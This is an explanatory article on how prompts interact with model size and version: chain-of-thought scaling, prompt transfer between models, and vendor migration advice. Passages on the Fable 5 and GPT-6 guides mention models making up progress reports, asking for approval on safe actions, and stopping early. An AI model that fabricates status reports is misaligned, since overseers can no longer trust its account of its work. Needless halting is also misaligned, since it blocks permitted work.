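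Two control experiments suggest that the content of the steps mattered. When the largest LaMDA wrote a row of dots before its answer, it scored 6.4%, about the same as without reasoning. When it gave its reasoning after the answer, it scored 6.1%.

In their paper on emergent abilities, Wei and colleagues write that chain-of-thought prompting begins to help at about 10^23 training operations, or roughly 100 billion parameters. It tripled the score of PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version, which is below the parameter threshold but above the training threshold, at 2.9 × 10^23 operations.

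Neither threshold applies to current models. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the necessary size keeps falling as developers train models to reason in steps, and that small models can also learn to do so from the outputs of large ones. Pushkin and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, the same test used in 2022.

| Model | Problem only | With "Let's think step by step" | Best with human-written examples |
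|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

Mathstral already reasons in steps without being told to, so asking for steps raises its score by only 2.3 points, and having it imitate someone else's solutions lowers it by about 10. Llama, a general-purpose model, sometimes gives an answer first and then justifies it, and asking for steps raises its score by 14 points. Pushkin and colleagues conclude that worked examples increasingly distract models as they get better at reasoning. The evidence is strong only for Mathstral, because Qwen's best score with human-written examples was just 1 point below its score without them.

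In Aali and colleagues' experiment, a request to reason helped the smaller model more than the larger one, the reverse of the 2022 result. It raised the average score of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 by 9.7 points and that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 by 4.8. It lowered the score of o3 Mini, which reasons without being asked, by half a point. The benefit now depends mostly on whether the model already reasons without the prompt. Size mattered in 2022 because no model in the comparison had been trained to reason step by step, and only the large ones could do it from a few examples.

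### Three ways to rank two sizes

A tester can compare a larger model with a smaller one by using one shared prompt, averaging each model's scores over many prompts, or comparing each model's best score. Aali and colleagues' results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, show how much this choice can matter. The average and best scores below cover five prompts or prompting methods.

| Method | Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | Qwen3 (4 billion) | Larger model's lead |
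|---|---|---|---|
| HELM's standard prompt for both | 64.7% | 44.9% | 19.8 points |
| Average over the five | 64.2% | 58.0% | 6.2 points |
| Best of the five for each model | 68.5% | 68.6% | −0.1 points |

Each row can be used to answer a legitimate question, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size because the models come from different developers and Qwen3 is eight months newer.

Testing models with the same prompt shows which one does better with that prompt. This is the right comparison for someone who can't change the prompt, and it needs only one run per model. HELM uses plain prompts to encourage models that work without special phrasing. But the shared prompt may happen to suit one model better than the others.

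The average shows which model does better for people who write their own prompts. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend it to developers reporting results for a new model. Testing 200 paraphrases in full takes 200 times as many runs as testing one, but a tester can estimate the average with far fewer by drawing a random paraphrase for each question. Mizrahi and colleagues did this for OpenAI's models and repeated it 20 times to reduce the noise. The average depends on which prompts go into it. On a rhyming task, Falcon with 7 billion parameters scored 74% with its best paraphrase and 17% on average, so including many prompts that nobody would use could make a capable model look weak.

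Comparing each model's best prompt suits a company that will build one product and can tune the prompt for it. The search can take fairly little compute. Mizrahi and colleagues tried about 175 paraphrases on ten questions, the best 100 on ten more, and the best ten on the rest. For a test of 100 questions, this takes 3,550 answers instead of 17,500. Improving a prompt through small changes works less well, because Sclar and colleagues found that two successive formatting changes moved the score in the same direction no more often than chance.

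The best prompt can also cost more to use. In Aali and colleagues' study, the most expensive prompt search cost less than $10, but the prompts it produced added about 1,800 tokens to every query. A simple request to reason added 164 tokens and achieved nearly the same average score.

The best prompt's score also tends to be too high, because that prompt won partly by luck. Suppose 200 prompts each have a true success rate of 50%, and each is tested on 100 questions. If the errors are independent, the best prompt will score about 64% on average. When all prompts share the same questions, the errors are less independent and the inflation is smaller. Mizrahi and colleagues advise testing the chosen prompt again on new questions. Comparing two model sizes also requires trying the same number of prompts on each, or the model with more tries will gain an advantage unrelated to its size.

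## Prompts moved from one model to another

Tuning a prompt takes many test runs, so a developer may want to reuse one model's prompt on another. Testers also reuse a prompt when they tune it on one of two siblings and then give it to both. The source is the model the prompt was tuned on, and the target is the model that receives it. A prompt is native when the source and target are the same model.

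### Gain and shortfall

Researchers who say that a prompt transfers, or that it doesn't, may be making either of two comparisons. Let S(T, P) be the score of target T with prompt P, while the harness, effort and metric stay fixed. Then

gain = S(T, transferred prompt) − S(T, plain prompt)

shortfall = S(T, native prompt) − S(T, transferred prompt)

The gain is how much higher the target model scores with the borrowed prompt than with a plain one. The shortfall is how much lower it scores with the borrowed prompt than with its own tuned prompt. The two add up to the native gain, which is how much the tuned prompt improves on the plain one.

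Suppose a model scores 60% with a plain prompt, 66% with a prompt tuned on another model, and 75% with a prompt tuned on the model itself. The other model's prompt scores 6 points above the plain prompt and 9 points below the model's own. Whether a paper says that the prompt transfers will depend on which of these differences it reports. A company should tune a prompt on its own model if it can afford to, and use the other model's prompt if the alternative is the plain one.

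Neither measure compares the target's score with the source's. If the source scores 90% with the same prompt, the 24-point drop to the target's 66% may mean only that the source is the better model.

Both measures also depend on how much effort went into the prompts used for comparison. A careless plain prompt makes the gain look larger, and a weak search for the native prompt makes the shortfall look smaller or can even make it negative.

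Testing two models from the same family with one model's native prompt puts the other at a disadvantage. Suppose a larger model leads a smaller one by 5 points when each uses its native prompt, but scores 9 points lower with the smaller model's prompt than with its own. If the tester gives both models the smaller one's prompt, the larger model will lose by 4 points.

### The same examples in a different order

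Lu and co-authors (2022), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, gave the first clear evidence that a prompt that works well on one size of model may not work well on another. They put four solved examples in all 24 possible orders and tested each order on models of several sizes. The rankings of the orders on a model with 2.7 billion parameters and one with 175 billion had a correlation of only about 0.05, so an order that did well on one was hardly more likely to do well on the other. One order scored 88.7% on one size of GPT-2 and 51.6% on another.

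All 24 prompts contain the same examples in different orders, so they all give a model the same information about the task. The differences can only come from how each model reacts to the order. The experiment shows that these reactions differ between model sizes, but it does not show that useful information in a prompt fails to carry over from one model to another. It also used GPT-2 and GPT-3, which are much more erratic than current models.

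### Gains on classification, chess and creative writing

More recent studies use prompts tuned by a program. One such program, GEPA, has a language model read another model's mistakes and propose better instructions, then keeps the versions that score well. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael et al., 2026) ran GEPA separately on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. It then gave each model the system prompts tuned on the other ten and tested it on 400 questions from ANLI, where a model must decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither.

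With the prompts the search found, the models scored an average of 1.4 points lower than with the baseline prompt they started from. The search ran for only 20 steps of 20 questions each, and a longer one might have found better prompts.

Chlenski and colleagues also found the results asymmetric, since moving a prompt from one model to another had a different effect from moving one the other way. For single pairs, this is weak evidence. On average, a model gave the same answer as before on 90.4% of the questions, so a new prompt changed about 38 answers out of 400. If each change was as likely to help as to hurt, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is at most about

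√38 / 400 ≈ 1.5 points

and a typical pair's result is within the range of chance. Some asymmetry would appear even if no direction were really better. The average over all 110 pairs is more reliable, though every pair used the same 400 questions.

Transfers went better on chess puzzles. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) started from a one-sentence instruction to find the best move and improved it with six tuning programs. They took the best prompt from each of seven models and tried it on the other models in a group of eight. Of the 49 transfers, 31 raised the receiving model's score on 559 puzzles, 16 lowered it and two left it unchanged.

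One prompt, tuned on a model called Jev 1.13, produced seven of the 31 improvements. It raised the score of every other model by between 0.18 and 3.10 points. Without that prompt, there were 24 improvements and 16 losses. If each of these 40 results were a coin toss, at least 24 would be improvements about 13% of the time. Of all the models, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most from the prompt tuned on it, but that prompt lowered the scores of five of the seven other models.

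Jev's prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%. The best method for tuning prompts on DeepSeek itself had reached an average of 16.3%, so Jev's prompt had a shortfall of about −1.3 points. The negative shortfall means that the search on DeepSeek missed a prompt at least as good as Jev's, not that DeepSeek does better in general with prompts from other models.

Lesort and colleagues picked each model's source prompt by its accuracy on the test puzzles, then used the same puzzles to measure transfer. The highest score among several prompts is partly due to luck, so the native scores are probably somewhat too high, and shortfalls calculated from them would be too large.

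In *One Model, Many Modes*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) report large gains from reusing prompts across models in the same family. To get more varied answers to creative requests, they searched for ten system prompts that make a model behave differently and picked one at random for each answer. They ran the search on Qwen3-1.7B and then used the same ten prompts on two larger models in the family. A judge model rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the table shows the change from ordinary sampling.

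| Model | Quality | Diversity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion (source) | −0.46 | +2.29 | +2.55 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion (mixture of experts) | −0.45 | +2.62 | +2.97 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | −0.11 | +1.28 | +2.09 |

The 30-billion-parameter model gained more than the source model. But much of this gain probably has little to do with tuning, because almost any ten different system prompts will make answers more varied. Chen and colleagues also tested ten prompts that a language model had written without any search. Averaged over three smaller models and four sets of tasks, these prompts raised diversity from 1.92 to 2.95, while the tuned prompts raised it to 3.43. The untuned prompts achieved about two thirds of the tuned prompts' improvement in diversity and almost nine tenths of their improvement in novelty. The transfer result shows that a varied set of prompts stays useful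 on a larger model from the same family, but it is weaker evidence that the results of a search on one model carry over to another.

### Shortfall when each model also has its own prompt

To measure the shortfall, researchers must also tune a prompt on every target model. Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026) did this in *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* for four small models, two from Qwen3 and two from Gemma 4. They ran each model on programming problems with reasoning switched on and off, and collected the problems where the switch changed the result. A larger model read both answers and the written reasoning, explained why reasoning had helped or hurt, and condensed its explanations into short advice. The small model then received this advice with reasoning off. For example, the advice for predicting whether a program will crash includes checking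 the types of the actual inputs and not mentally repairing bad ones.

The researchers then gave each model the advice derived from the other three. The table gives gains and shortfalls in percentage points. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems. In input prediction, the model must find an input that fits a program's behavior.

| Task | Native gain | Gain from another model's advice | Shortfall | Transfers that helped | Transfers that hurt |
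|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting errors | 6.0 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 48 | 9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 3.6 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 34 | 9 |
| Predicting inputs | 3.5 | −0.7 | 4.2 | 32 | 25 |
| Predicting outputs | 0.8 | −0.7 | 1.5 | 34 | 25 |
| All | 3.5 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 148 | 68 |

Advice taken from another model kept about three quarters of the gain from the model's own advice on the first two tasks and none of it on the other two. Overall, it raised scores by 1.3 points but fell 2.2 points short of the model's own advice. Whether this experiment shows that prompts transfer therefore depends on which of these two measures is used.

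On the last two tasks, more transfers helped than hurt, but the average change was negative because the losses were larger than the gains. For someone moving a prompt to a single new model, the chance of a large loss therefore matters more than the average, and testing the prompt on that model would reveal such a loss.

A stronger claim about native prompts comes from Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PMPO*, who state that prompts consistently perform best on the model that produced them. PMPO is a tuning method that scores a prompt by the loss the model assigns to the correct answers, so the model doesn't have to write any answers during scoring. To find out which parts of a prompt matter, the program hides one segment at a time and calculates

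change = loss with the segment hidden − loss with the full prompt

A positive change means the segment was helping. The model then rewrites the prompt using this information and the examples it did worst on, and the program keeps the version with the lowest loss.

Zhao and colleagues tuned prompts on five models for Navigate, a task in which a model must decide whether a series of movements leads back to the starting point. They then tried every prompt on every model. The table shows accuracy in percent, with a row for each model tested (the target) and a column for each model the prompt was tuned on (the source).

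| Target | Qwen2.5 0.5B | DeepSeek 1.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 58.0 | 56.8 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 61.2 | 77.2 | 70.0 | 64.0 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.8 | 79.2 | 80.0 | 85.2 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2 | 94.8 | 89.6 | 96.0 | 95.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 97.2 | 94.8 | 95.2 | 97.2 | 98.0 |

The claim does not hold for two of the five targets. Llama 3.1 scored 80.0% with its own prompt, 85.2% with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen's and 86.0% with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen's. The smallest Qwen did equally well with its own prompt and the largest model's. The other three models scored highest with their own prompts, but only DeepSeek's margin was clear. All the scores are multiples of 0.4%, which suggests 250 questions, so the margins for the two largest models would be one question and two questions.

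Llama's advantage with another model's prompt is also uncertain. A lead of 6 points on 250 questions is about 1.8 standard errors if the errors under the two prompts are independent. But a real advantage is plausible, because PMPO has the model rewrite its own prompt, and a weaker model may write a worse one. A stronger model's prompt may be well enough written to outweigh the lack of tuning on the target model.

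The table includes no plain prompt for comparison, so it shows shortfalls but not gains. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues used the prompt tuned on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o, and all three models improved on Navigate. The researchers describe this as strong transferability. Their description is compatible with the table, since a moved prompt can do better than a plain one and still show a shortfall.

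### Cutting a prompt down to what one model needs

Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, studied what a prompt does for a model by deleting as much of it as possible. The prompt, 1,749 characters long, shows a model how to break a request for a Python function into numbered requirements and a logical formula. Their program deletes a piece of the prompt and keeps the deletion if the model's output on two test cases still matches the output with the full prompt. On average, the program removed 65% of the characters, mostly ordinary prose and notes on how the examples relate to each other.

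They did this for six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, then ran each shortened prompt on the other five models. A shortened prompt succeeds if it reproduces the full prompt's output, so success here is neither a gain nor a shortfall as defined above.

| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers tried | 30 | 30 |
| Gave output in a valid form | 22 | 28 |
| Average accuracy of those | 78.1% | 75.1% |
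| Matched the full prompt exactly | 8 | 7 |

Alfageeh and colleagues conclude that prompts usually transfer between models. Most transfers did produce valid output, but only about a quarter preserved everything that the full prompt did. If invalid outputs count as zero, average accuracy was about 57% at temperature 0 and 70% at temperature 0.5. There were only two test cases, so the figures could be quite different for another set of requests.

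Shorter prompts tended to transfer worse. At temperature 0, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 produced a prompt of about 63 tokens that worked on no other model. At temperature 0.5, its shortened prompt had about 97 tokens and worked on all five others, with an average accuracy of 93%. The researchers infer that the source model had deleted text that it could fill in itself but that other models still needed. But length does not fully explain this, because Llama 3.3's prompt of about 29 tokens worked at least partly on four of its five target models.

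Here too, models sometimes did better with a prompt shortened on another model than with one shortened on themselves. Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters reproduced 90.8% of the expected output with its own shortened prompt, and 100% with those shortened on three other models. Its own prompt had only just passed the check when the program stopped deleting, so it had little margin for error.

### Task knowledge and repairs for one model's habits

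These results make more sense if a tuned prompt contains two kinds of material. Some of it is knowledge about the task, such as what counts as a correct answer or which cases people tend to overlook. The rest consists of repairs, which correct something that the source model tends to do wrong. Let k be the value of the task knowledge, r the value of the repairs on the source, and h the harm that the same repairs do on another model. If the knowledge is equally useful to every model, then

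native gain = k + r

gain after transfer = k − h

shortfall = r + h

In the experiment with advice from reasoning traces, the native gain was 3.5 points and the gain after transfer was 1.3. If the repairs did not help other models on average, the task knowledge added between 1.3 and 3.5 points, and the repairs added at most 2.2. On ANLI, the average gain after transfer was −1.4, so the repairs must have lowered other models' scores by at least 1.4 points on average. These limits are rough because the same knowledge helps some models more than others. For example, a model that already checks input types gains nothing from advice to check them.

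In AgentFloor, an added instruction to submit the answer helped one Ministral model and none of the four others that received it, so it only repaired a fault in that model. Choosing the order of examples also adjusts a prompt to a single model, because the order adds no knowledge.

Jev's chess prompt may be the opposite case. Jev selects its move from a list of legal moves instead of writing it, so it can't make formatting mistakes or break the rules. Tuning the prompt could therefore raise the score only by leading Jev to better moves, which might explain why the prompt helped every other model. Lesort and colleagues did not test this explanation.

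Chlenski and colleagues provide evidence that models react differently to the same instructions. They gave all eleven models the same ten alternative system prompts and measured how much each prompt shifted a model's preference between answers on each question. On average, the shifts in one model accounted for only about 9% of the variation in another's shifts. A prompt that corrects one model's answers to certain questions is therefore likely to affect different questions in another model.

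Faisal and colleagues found that, with advice borrowed from a source model, the target model solved 47% of the problems that it alone had failed, but 21% of those that both models had failed. One might expect the reverse, since two models that fail the same problem would seem to need the same correction. Prompts also did not transfer noticeably better between models that shared more errors (correlation 0.10).

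This counts against shared mistakes as the main reason for transfer, but a simpler explanation for the gap between the two rescue rates is that problems both models fail are probably harder than problems only one fails. Each model's output was also partly random, and each model answered each problem only once, so a model could have solved some of the easier problems on a second attempt without advice. Rerunning the original prompt would show how many.

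In the same study, warnings seemed to do harm when advice transferred badly. The advice consisted of things to do, drawn from cases where reasoning had helped, and warnings, drawn from cases where reasoning had led the model astray. Removing the warnings lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points on error prediction and on LiveCodeBench, where the advice transferred well. On input prediction, where it transferred badly, removing them raised accuracy by 3.6 points, even for the models whose mistakes they were based on. The warnings may have been too specific to a few cases to help on new problems or new models.

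None of these experiments directly separated the two kinds of material. A researcher could do so by splitting tuned prompts into statements about the task and corrections of the source model's behavior, then moving each part to another model on its own. If the explanation is right, the statements would keep most of their value and the corrections would lose theirs.

### From small to large and from large to small

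There are reasons to expect prompts to transfer better from small models to large ones than from large to small. A large model can usually follow instructions written for a small one, even if it doesn't need them all, while a small model may fail to follow a long, demanding prompt. In early results, chain-of-thought prompting helped only large models, which fits this explanation. Lesort and colleagues cite earlier research in which prompts from small models worked on larger ones, but those from large models did worse on smaller ones. In their own chess experiment, they saw this pattern in only a few cases.

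Zhao and colleagues also report that prompts tuned on large models often do worse on small ones. Their table supports this for the two smallest models, which lost 8.6 points on average when they used a larger model's prompt instead of their own. But the mid-sized model, Llama 3.1, scored higher with either larger model's prompt than with its own. Over all ten transfers in each direction, models lost an average of 4.9 points with prompts from larger models and 4.6 points with prompts from smaller ones, which is practically the same.

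The average combines targets with different results. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen scored at least 94.8% with every prompt, including 97.2% with the one from its smallest sibling. The task was easy for it whatever the prompt said, so a large shortfall was unlikely. DeepSeek's scores ranged from 58.4% to 77.2%. Large models may look more tolerant of borrowed prompts partly because researchers test them on tasks they have nearly mastered. The source of the prompt could matter more for them on a harder test.

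Prompts shortened on a large model seem riskier to move to another model. Alfageeh and colleagues could delete about 79% to 86% of the text for the two models with 70 billion parameters or more, but only about half for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. A prompt cut to the minimum for the larger model may lack details that the smaller one needs. But size did not determine how well a prompt transferred. The prompt shortened on Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, transferred best at temperature 0, and the only prompt that failed on every other model came from a mid-sized model.

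Tuning a prompt on a small model and testing it on a larger one from the same family is therefore a reasonable way to save money, and the creative-writing prompts show that it can work. The evidence does not support a general rule that moving prompts from small models to large ones is safe, or that moving them from large to small fails. The model receiving the prompt matters more than the direction, and very weak models are the most likely to do worse with a transferred prompt.

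### Rewriting a prompt for its new model

Instead of moving a prompt unchanged or starting a new search, a developer can try to translate it. *MAPO* (2023), short for model-adaptive prompt optimization, trains a separate model to do the rewriting for a particular target:

1. A language model writes many variants of each original prompt.
2. The target answers with every variant, and the researchers keep those that lead to the best answers.
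3. The rewriting model trains on pairs of original and successful prompts.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for rewrites that suit the target.

The paper reports improvements in question answering, classification and text generation. But the method needs a lot of data from each target model, which is a burden for a developer who changes models often.

*PromptBridge* (2025) avoids training. Its researchers call the problem "model drifting", by which they mean that a reused prompt does worse than one tuned for the target. In the terms used here, model drifting is a shortfall. The method has four steps:

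1. The developer selects a small set of practice tasks.
2. For each task, a program tunes one prompt on the source and another on the target, by repeatedly testing a prompt and revising it in response to the errors.
3. A language model compares the pairs and describes how the target's prompts differ from the source's.
4. For a new task, a language model uses this description to rewrite the existing source prompt, with no further search.

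The paper reports higher accuracy than with the unchanged prompt, both for single models and for teams of agents.

PromptBridge relies on a model behaving consistently across tasks. If a target model always needs a reminder about output format, the practice tasks will reveal this and the rewritten prompt can include it. But the practice tasks will be little help with the next task if each one needs different repairs, as the uneven results for borrowed advice suggest may happen. A translated prompt has some value if it beats the unchanged one, but a developer deciding whether to skip a new search also needs to know how far it falls short of a prompt tuned directly for the target model with a realistic budget.

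## What developers advise when a model is replaced

A company that moves an application to a newer model usually has a prompt that its staff adjusted to fix the old model's faults one by one. OpenAI and Anthropic publish guides on what to change. The two developers see many deployments, but they rarely publish the tests behind their advice.

### OpenAI on shorter prompts

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises developers not to carry over every instruction from an older prompt. Such prompts often spell out each step because earlier models needed more help staying on track. With GPT-5.5, that detail can add noise, narrow the model's search or make its answers mechanical. The guide recommends describing the desired outcome and keeping words such as "always" and "never" for rules without exceptions. OpenAI's *Model guidance* page also advises developers to treat GPT-5.5 as a new model family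 to tune for, starting with the smallest prompt that still meets the product's requirements.

According to OpenAI's guide for the next model, *Using GPT-5.6*, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of the company's internal coding-agent tests, while total tokens fell by 41–66% and cost by 33–67%. OpenAI calls these ranges directional and gives no starting scores, number of tasks or example prompts. It is also unclear whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. If the starting score were 60%, a 10% relative gain would raise it to 66%, while a 10-point gain would raise it to 70%.

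OpenAI suggests reviewing certain instructions, some of which correct a fault that the new model no longer has. GPT-5.6 writes more briefly than GPT-5.5 by default, so an old instruction to be concise can make its answers too short. Repeating "ask first" can make the model request approval for safe, expected actions.

A later model can also need new instructions. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 as proactive and suggests telling it which actions need confirmation. GPT-6 Astra is more likely to stop and ask a question, so OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* includes several paragraphs of prompt text telling it to continue. A strict confirmation rule written for GPT-5.6 might therefore make Astra pause even more. Astra can also be more sensitive to instructions in skills (files that an agent loads for particular jobs) and in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. OpenAI strongly recommends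 checking these files, because unclear or conflicting guidance may cause the model to stop early.

OpenAI offers its GPT-6 prompts as a starting point for the whole family, but says that they address behavior it observed in Astra and that developers should evaluate them on the model they choose. It reports no results for the cheaper models in the family. A developer using GPT-6 Luna therefore starts with corrections for another model's behavior, and the experiments on moving prompts between models suggest that some of those corrections will not help.

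### Anthropic on Fable 5 and its successors

Anthropic sells its models in tiers, from Haiku, the cheapest, through Sonnet and Opus to Fable. Anthropic warns in *Prompting Claude Fable 5* that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can lower its output quality. The company suggests removing older instructions if the model does better without them.

A leftover instruction telling the model to write out its internal reasoning in the reply can change which model answers. On Fable 5, this instruction can trigger a refusal, and applications with a fallback then send the request to the older Opus 4.8. A tester who did not record the fallbacks would credit some of Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

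Prompts for Fable 5 also need some additions. Anthropic found that telling the model to check each progress claim against a tool result nearly eliminated made-up status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. The model also rarely uses a tool for sending messages to the user unless the system prompt specifies when.

According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, prompts written for Fable 5 should work well on Fable 5.1 without changes, although a few old instructions now cause problems. Many prompts contain rules against bullet points because earlier models used too many in chat. Fable 5.1 already formats less, so these rules can remove structure that an answer needs. It also writes fewer updates, so an instruction to save all findings for the final response can leave users with no updates until the end.

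Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* gives the clearest documented case of an instruction that stops working. Fable 5.1 usually follows a line such as "answer directly without deliberating", but in Anthropic's tests such a line did not stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning first at medium effort or above. Anthropic advises deleting the line and lowering the effort setting instead.

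This can affect scores for reasons unrelated to ability. Developers can cap the number of tokens in a response, and reasoning tokens count towards the cap. If a developer set a low cap and relied on the line to prevent reasoning, Fable 5.2 may reach it before writing any answer. An accuracy test would count the empty reply as wrong, so the newer model could score lower than the one it replaced.

### A set of steps that helps one model and restricts another

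OpenAI advises against spelling out a sequence of steps unless every step is necessary. Its example is a prompt that tells the model to inspect A, then B, then compare every field before deciding what to do. Such a prompt can be good for one model and bad for another.

Suppose a shop uses a model to decide 100 refund requests. For 90 of them, the right procedure is to read the order, read the returns policy and compare the two. The other ten are for recalled products, which the shop must refund regardless of the policy. The recall notices are in a separate file. A weaker model given only the goal often doesn't check the policy, so someone adds the three steps to its prompt. Assume that both the weaker model and a stronger one follow these steps perfectly and look at nothing else.

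| Model | Prompt | Ordinary requests right (of 90) | Recalls right (of 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Goal only | 63 | 3 | 66 |
| Weaker | Goal and steps | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Stronger | Goal only | 88 | 8 | 96 |
| Stronger | Goal and steps | 90 | 0 | 90 |

The steps correct 27 of the weaker model's mistakes but make it miss three recalls, a net gain of 24. They correct two of the stronger model's mistakes but make it miss eight recalls, a net loss of 6. The two models tie when both prompts include the steps, but the stronger one leads by 30 points when neither prompt does and by 6 when each model has its better prompt. If the test contained no recalls, the steps would appear to help both models.

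A real model might notice the recall file and depart from the steps, so the loss could be smaller. But OpenAI says GPT-5.5 interprets prompts literally and thoroughly. The shop could also keep the steps and add one about recalls, but that wouldn't cover other exceptions that nobody had thought of.

### The system prompt of Claude Code

Anthropic reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that it removed over 80% of the system prompt in its harness, Claude Code, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding tests.

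One of the removed rules told the model to write no comments in code by default, and never more than one short line. Older models' comments were often wrong, so Anthropic accepted that the rule would sometimes go against what a user wanted or leave complex code unexplained. The new prompt tells the model to match the style of the surrounding code, including how many comments it has, which requires more judgment from the model but allows for more cases.

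Cat Wu of the Claude Code team gave another example in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). The old prompt told the model to always verify changes to a user interface, which wastes time when the user only wants a quick wording change. When the team reviewed the prompt, they found several instructions that were right only about 90% of the time.

In a release note of May 28, 2026, Anthropic (2026) made the shorter prompt the default for all models except Haiku, Sonnet, and Opus 4.7 and earlier. The exceptions are two smaller tiers and older versions of a larger one. Wu later told Willison that each model now has its own system prompt and that only the most capable ones get the 80% cut, but she described the rest simply as older models.

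An outside test supports the division by tier. *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, an article on the product-management site Product Compass, reports prompts its author captured from Claude Code. Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still received the full 2,094-word version, while the prompt for Opus 4.8 had shrunk from 2,686 words to 830. Sonnet 5 belongs to the same generation as Fable 5, so age alone does not explain the difference. The release note predates Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and neither the interview nor the captured prompts cover them, so it is unclear which version they receive.

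Comparing Fable 5 with Sonnet 5 in Claude Code therefore means comparing two different prompts as well as two models. That is useful to a customer choosing between the products, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size. It also doesn't show that the smaller models need the long prompt, because Anthropic has not published their scores with the short one. When Willison asked whether large models could write more detailed prompts for Haiku to make up for its weaker judgment, Wu replied that the team had no hard data.

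The finding of no measurable loss also does not show that old instructions do harm. Opus 5 and Fable 5 did not need the deleted text for those coding tests, but the text may not have been lowering their scores. Anthropic also kept some of the text elsewhere. It moved its instructions on code review and verification into skills that the model can load when needed, and put instructions for using tools into the tools' own descriptions.

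Like a prompt, a harness can compensate for a weaker model. Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models struggled to play the video game Pokémon FireRed even when the harness gave them extra tools, whereas Fable 5 finished it using only screenshots. Fable 5 evidently did not need the extra tools, but the comparison does not show that they would have made it perform worse.

### How far the advice can be trusted

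The guides agree on a plausible pattern in which developers add instructions to correct a model's faults and a later model no longer needs them. To show that the new model is the reason a shorter prompt works better, a tester would have to try both prompts on both models. Suppose the scores were these:

| | Old prompt | Short prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 70% | 78% |
| New model | 80% | 89% |

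The short prompt adds 9 points to the new model's score, a relative gain of 11%. But it also adds 8 points to the old model's, so most of the gain comes from replacing a poor prompt. OpenAI's 10–15% and Anthropic's finding of no loss both correspond only to the bottom row, and neither company has published figures for the top row.

The Fable 5.2 case is better evidence of a difference between models, because Anthropic describes how both versions respond to the same kind of line, but it doesn't publish how often Fable 5.1 follows the line. Wu told Willison that the company's testing does not give the team complete confidence that a change to the system prompt improves the results.

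The advice on examples is also inconsistent. Anthropic says that examples of tool use restrict its newest models to a narrow range of approaches. But Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers all its current models, calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure. Both could be right, since a developer may want every answer in the same format without wanting the model to solve every problem the same way. Together, they do not support a general rule to delete examples.

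Most of the advice also covers differences between model generations rather than between model sizes. Anthropic has separate prompting guides for Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, but each explains how the model differs from its predecessor in the same tier, not from the other two models. Anthropic does tell developers to assume that a technique described for a specific model was measured only on that model, and to test it before using it on another.

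### What to measure before and after a switch

Before switching, a careful user would record the old model's results with the current prompt, along with the harness, effort setting and token limit. The next run should change only the model. The user can then try a short prompt on the new model and, if the old model is still available, on that one too. These four combinations of model and prompt are the cells of the table above.

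Changing models can also change the effort level. Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Fable 5.2 to high, so a request that doesn't specify a level will run at a different one after a switch between them. Anthropic notes that the only signs will be different cost, speed and results. Setting the same level on both models only partly solves this, because a given level does not mean the same amount of reasoning on different models, so Anthropic recommends testing the effort levels again after a switch. For a move to GPT-5.6, OpenAI suggests trying the current level and the one below it.

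OpenAI recommends shortening a prompt by removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time and rerunning the same tests. It advises keeping examples and style guidance that meet a product requirement or correct a measured fault. The tests need enough tasks to detect a drop in the success rate. With 500 tasks and a success rate of about 80%, the standard error of the difference between two prompts is about 2.5 points if their errors are independent, so a real drop of 3 points could easily go unnoticed. Trying many deletions also makes it more likely that one will seem to help by luck, so the final prompt needs testing on new tasks.

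A user who measures only the success rate will miss several of the problems described in these guides. The user should also count empty replies, refusals, requests that another model answered, unnecessary requests for permission and actions nobody asked for, and measure tokens, time and cost. The test tasks should include some on which the usual procedure gives the wrong result, as with the recalled products. If refused requests go to an older model, the user should test the new prompt on that model too.
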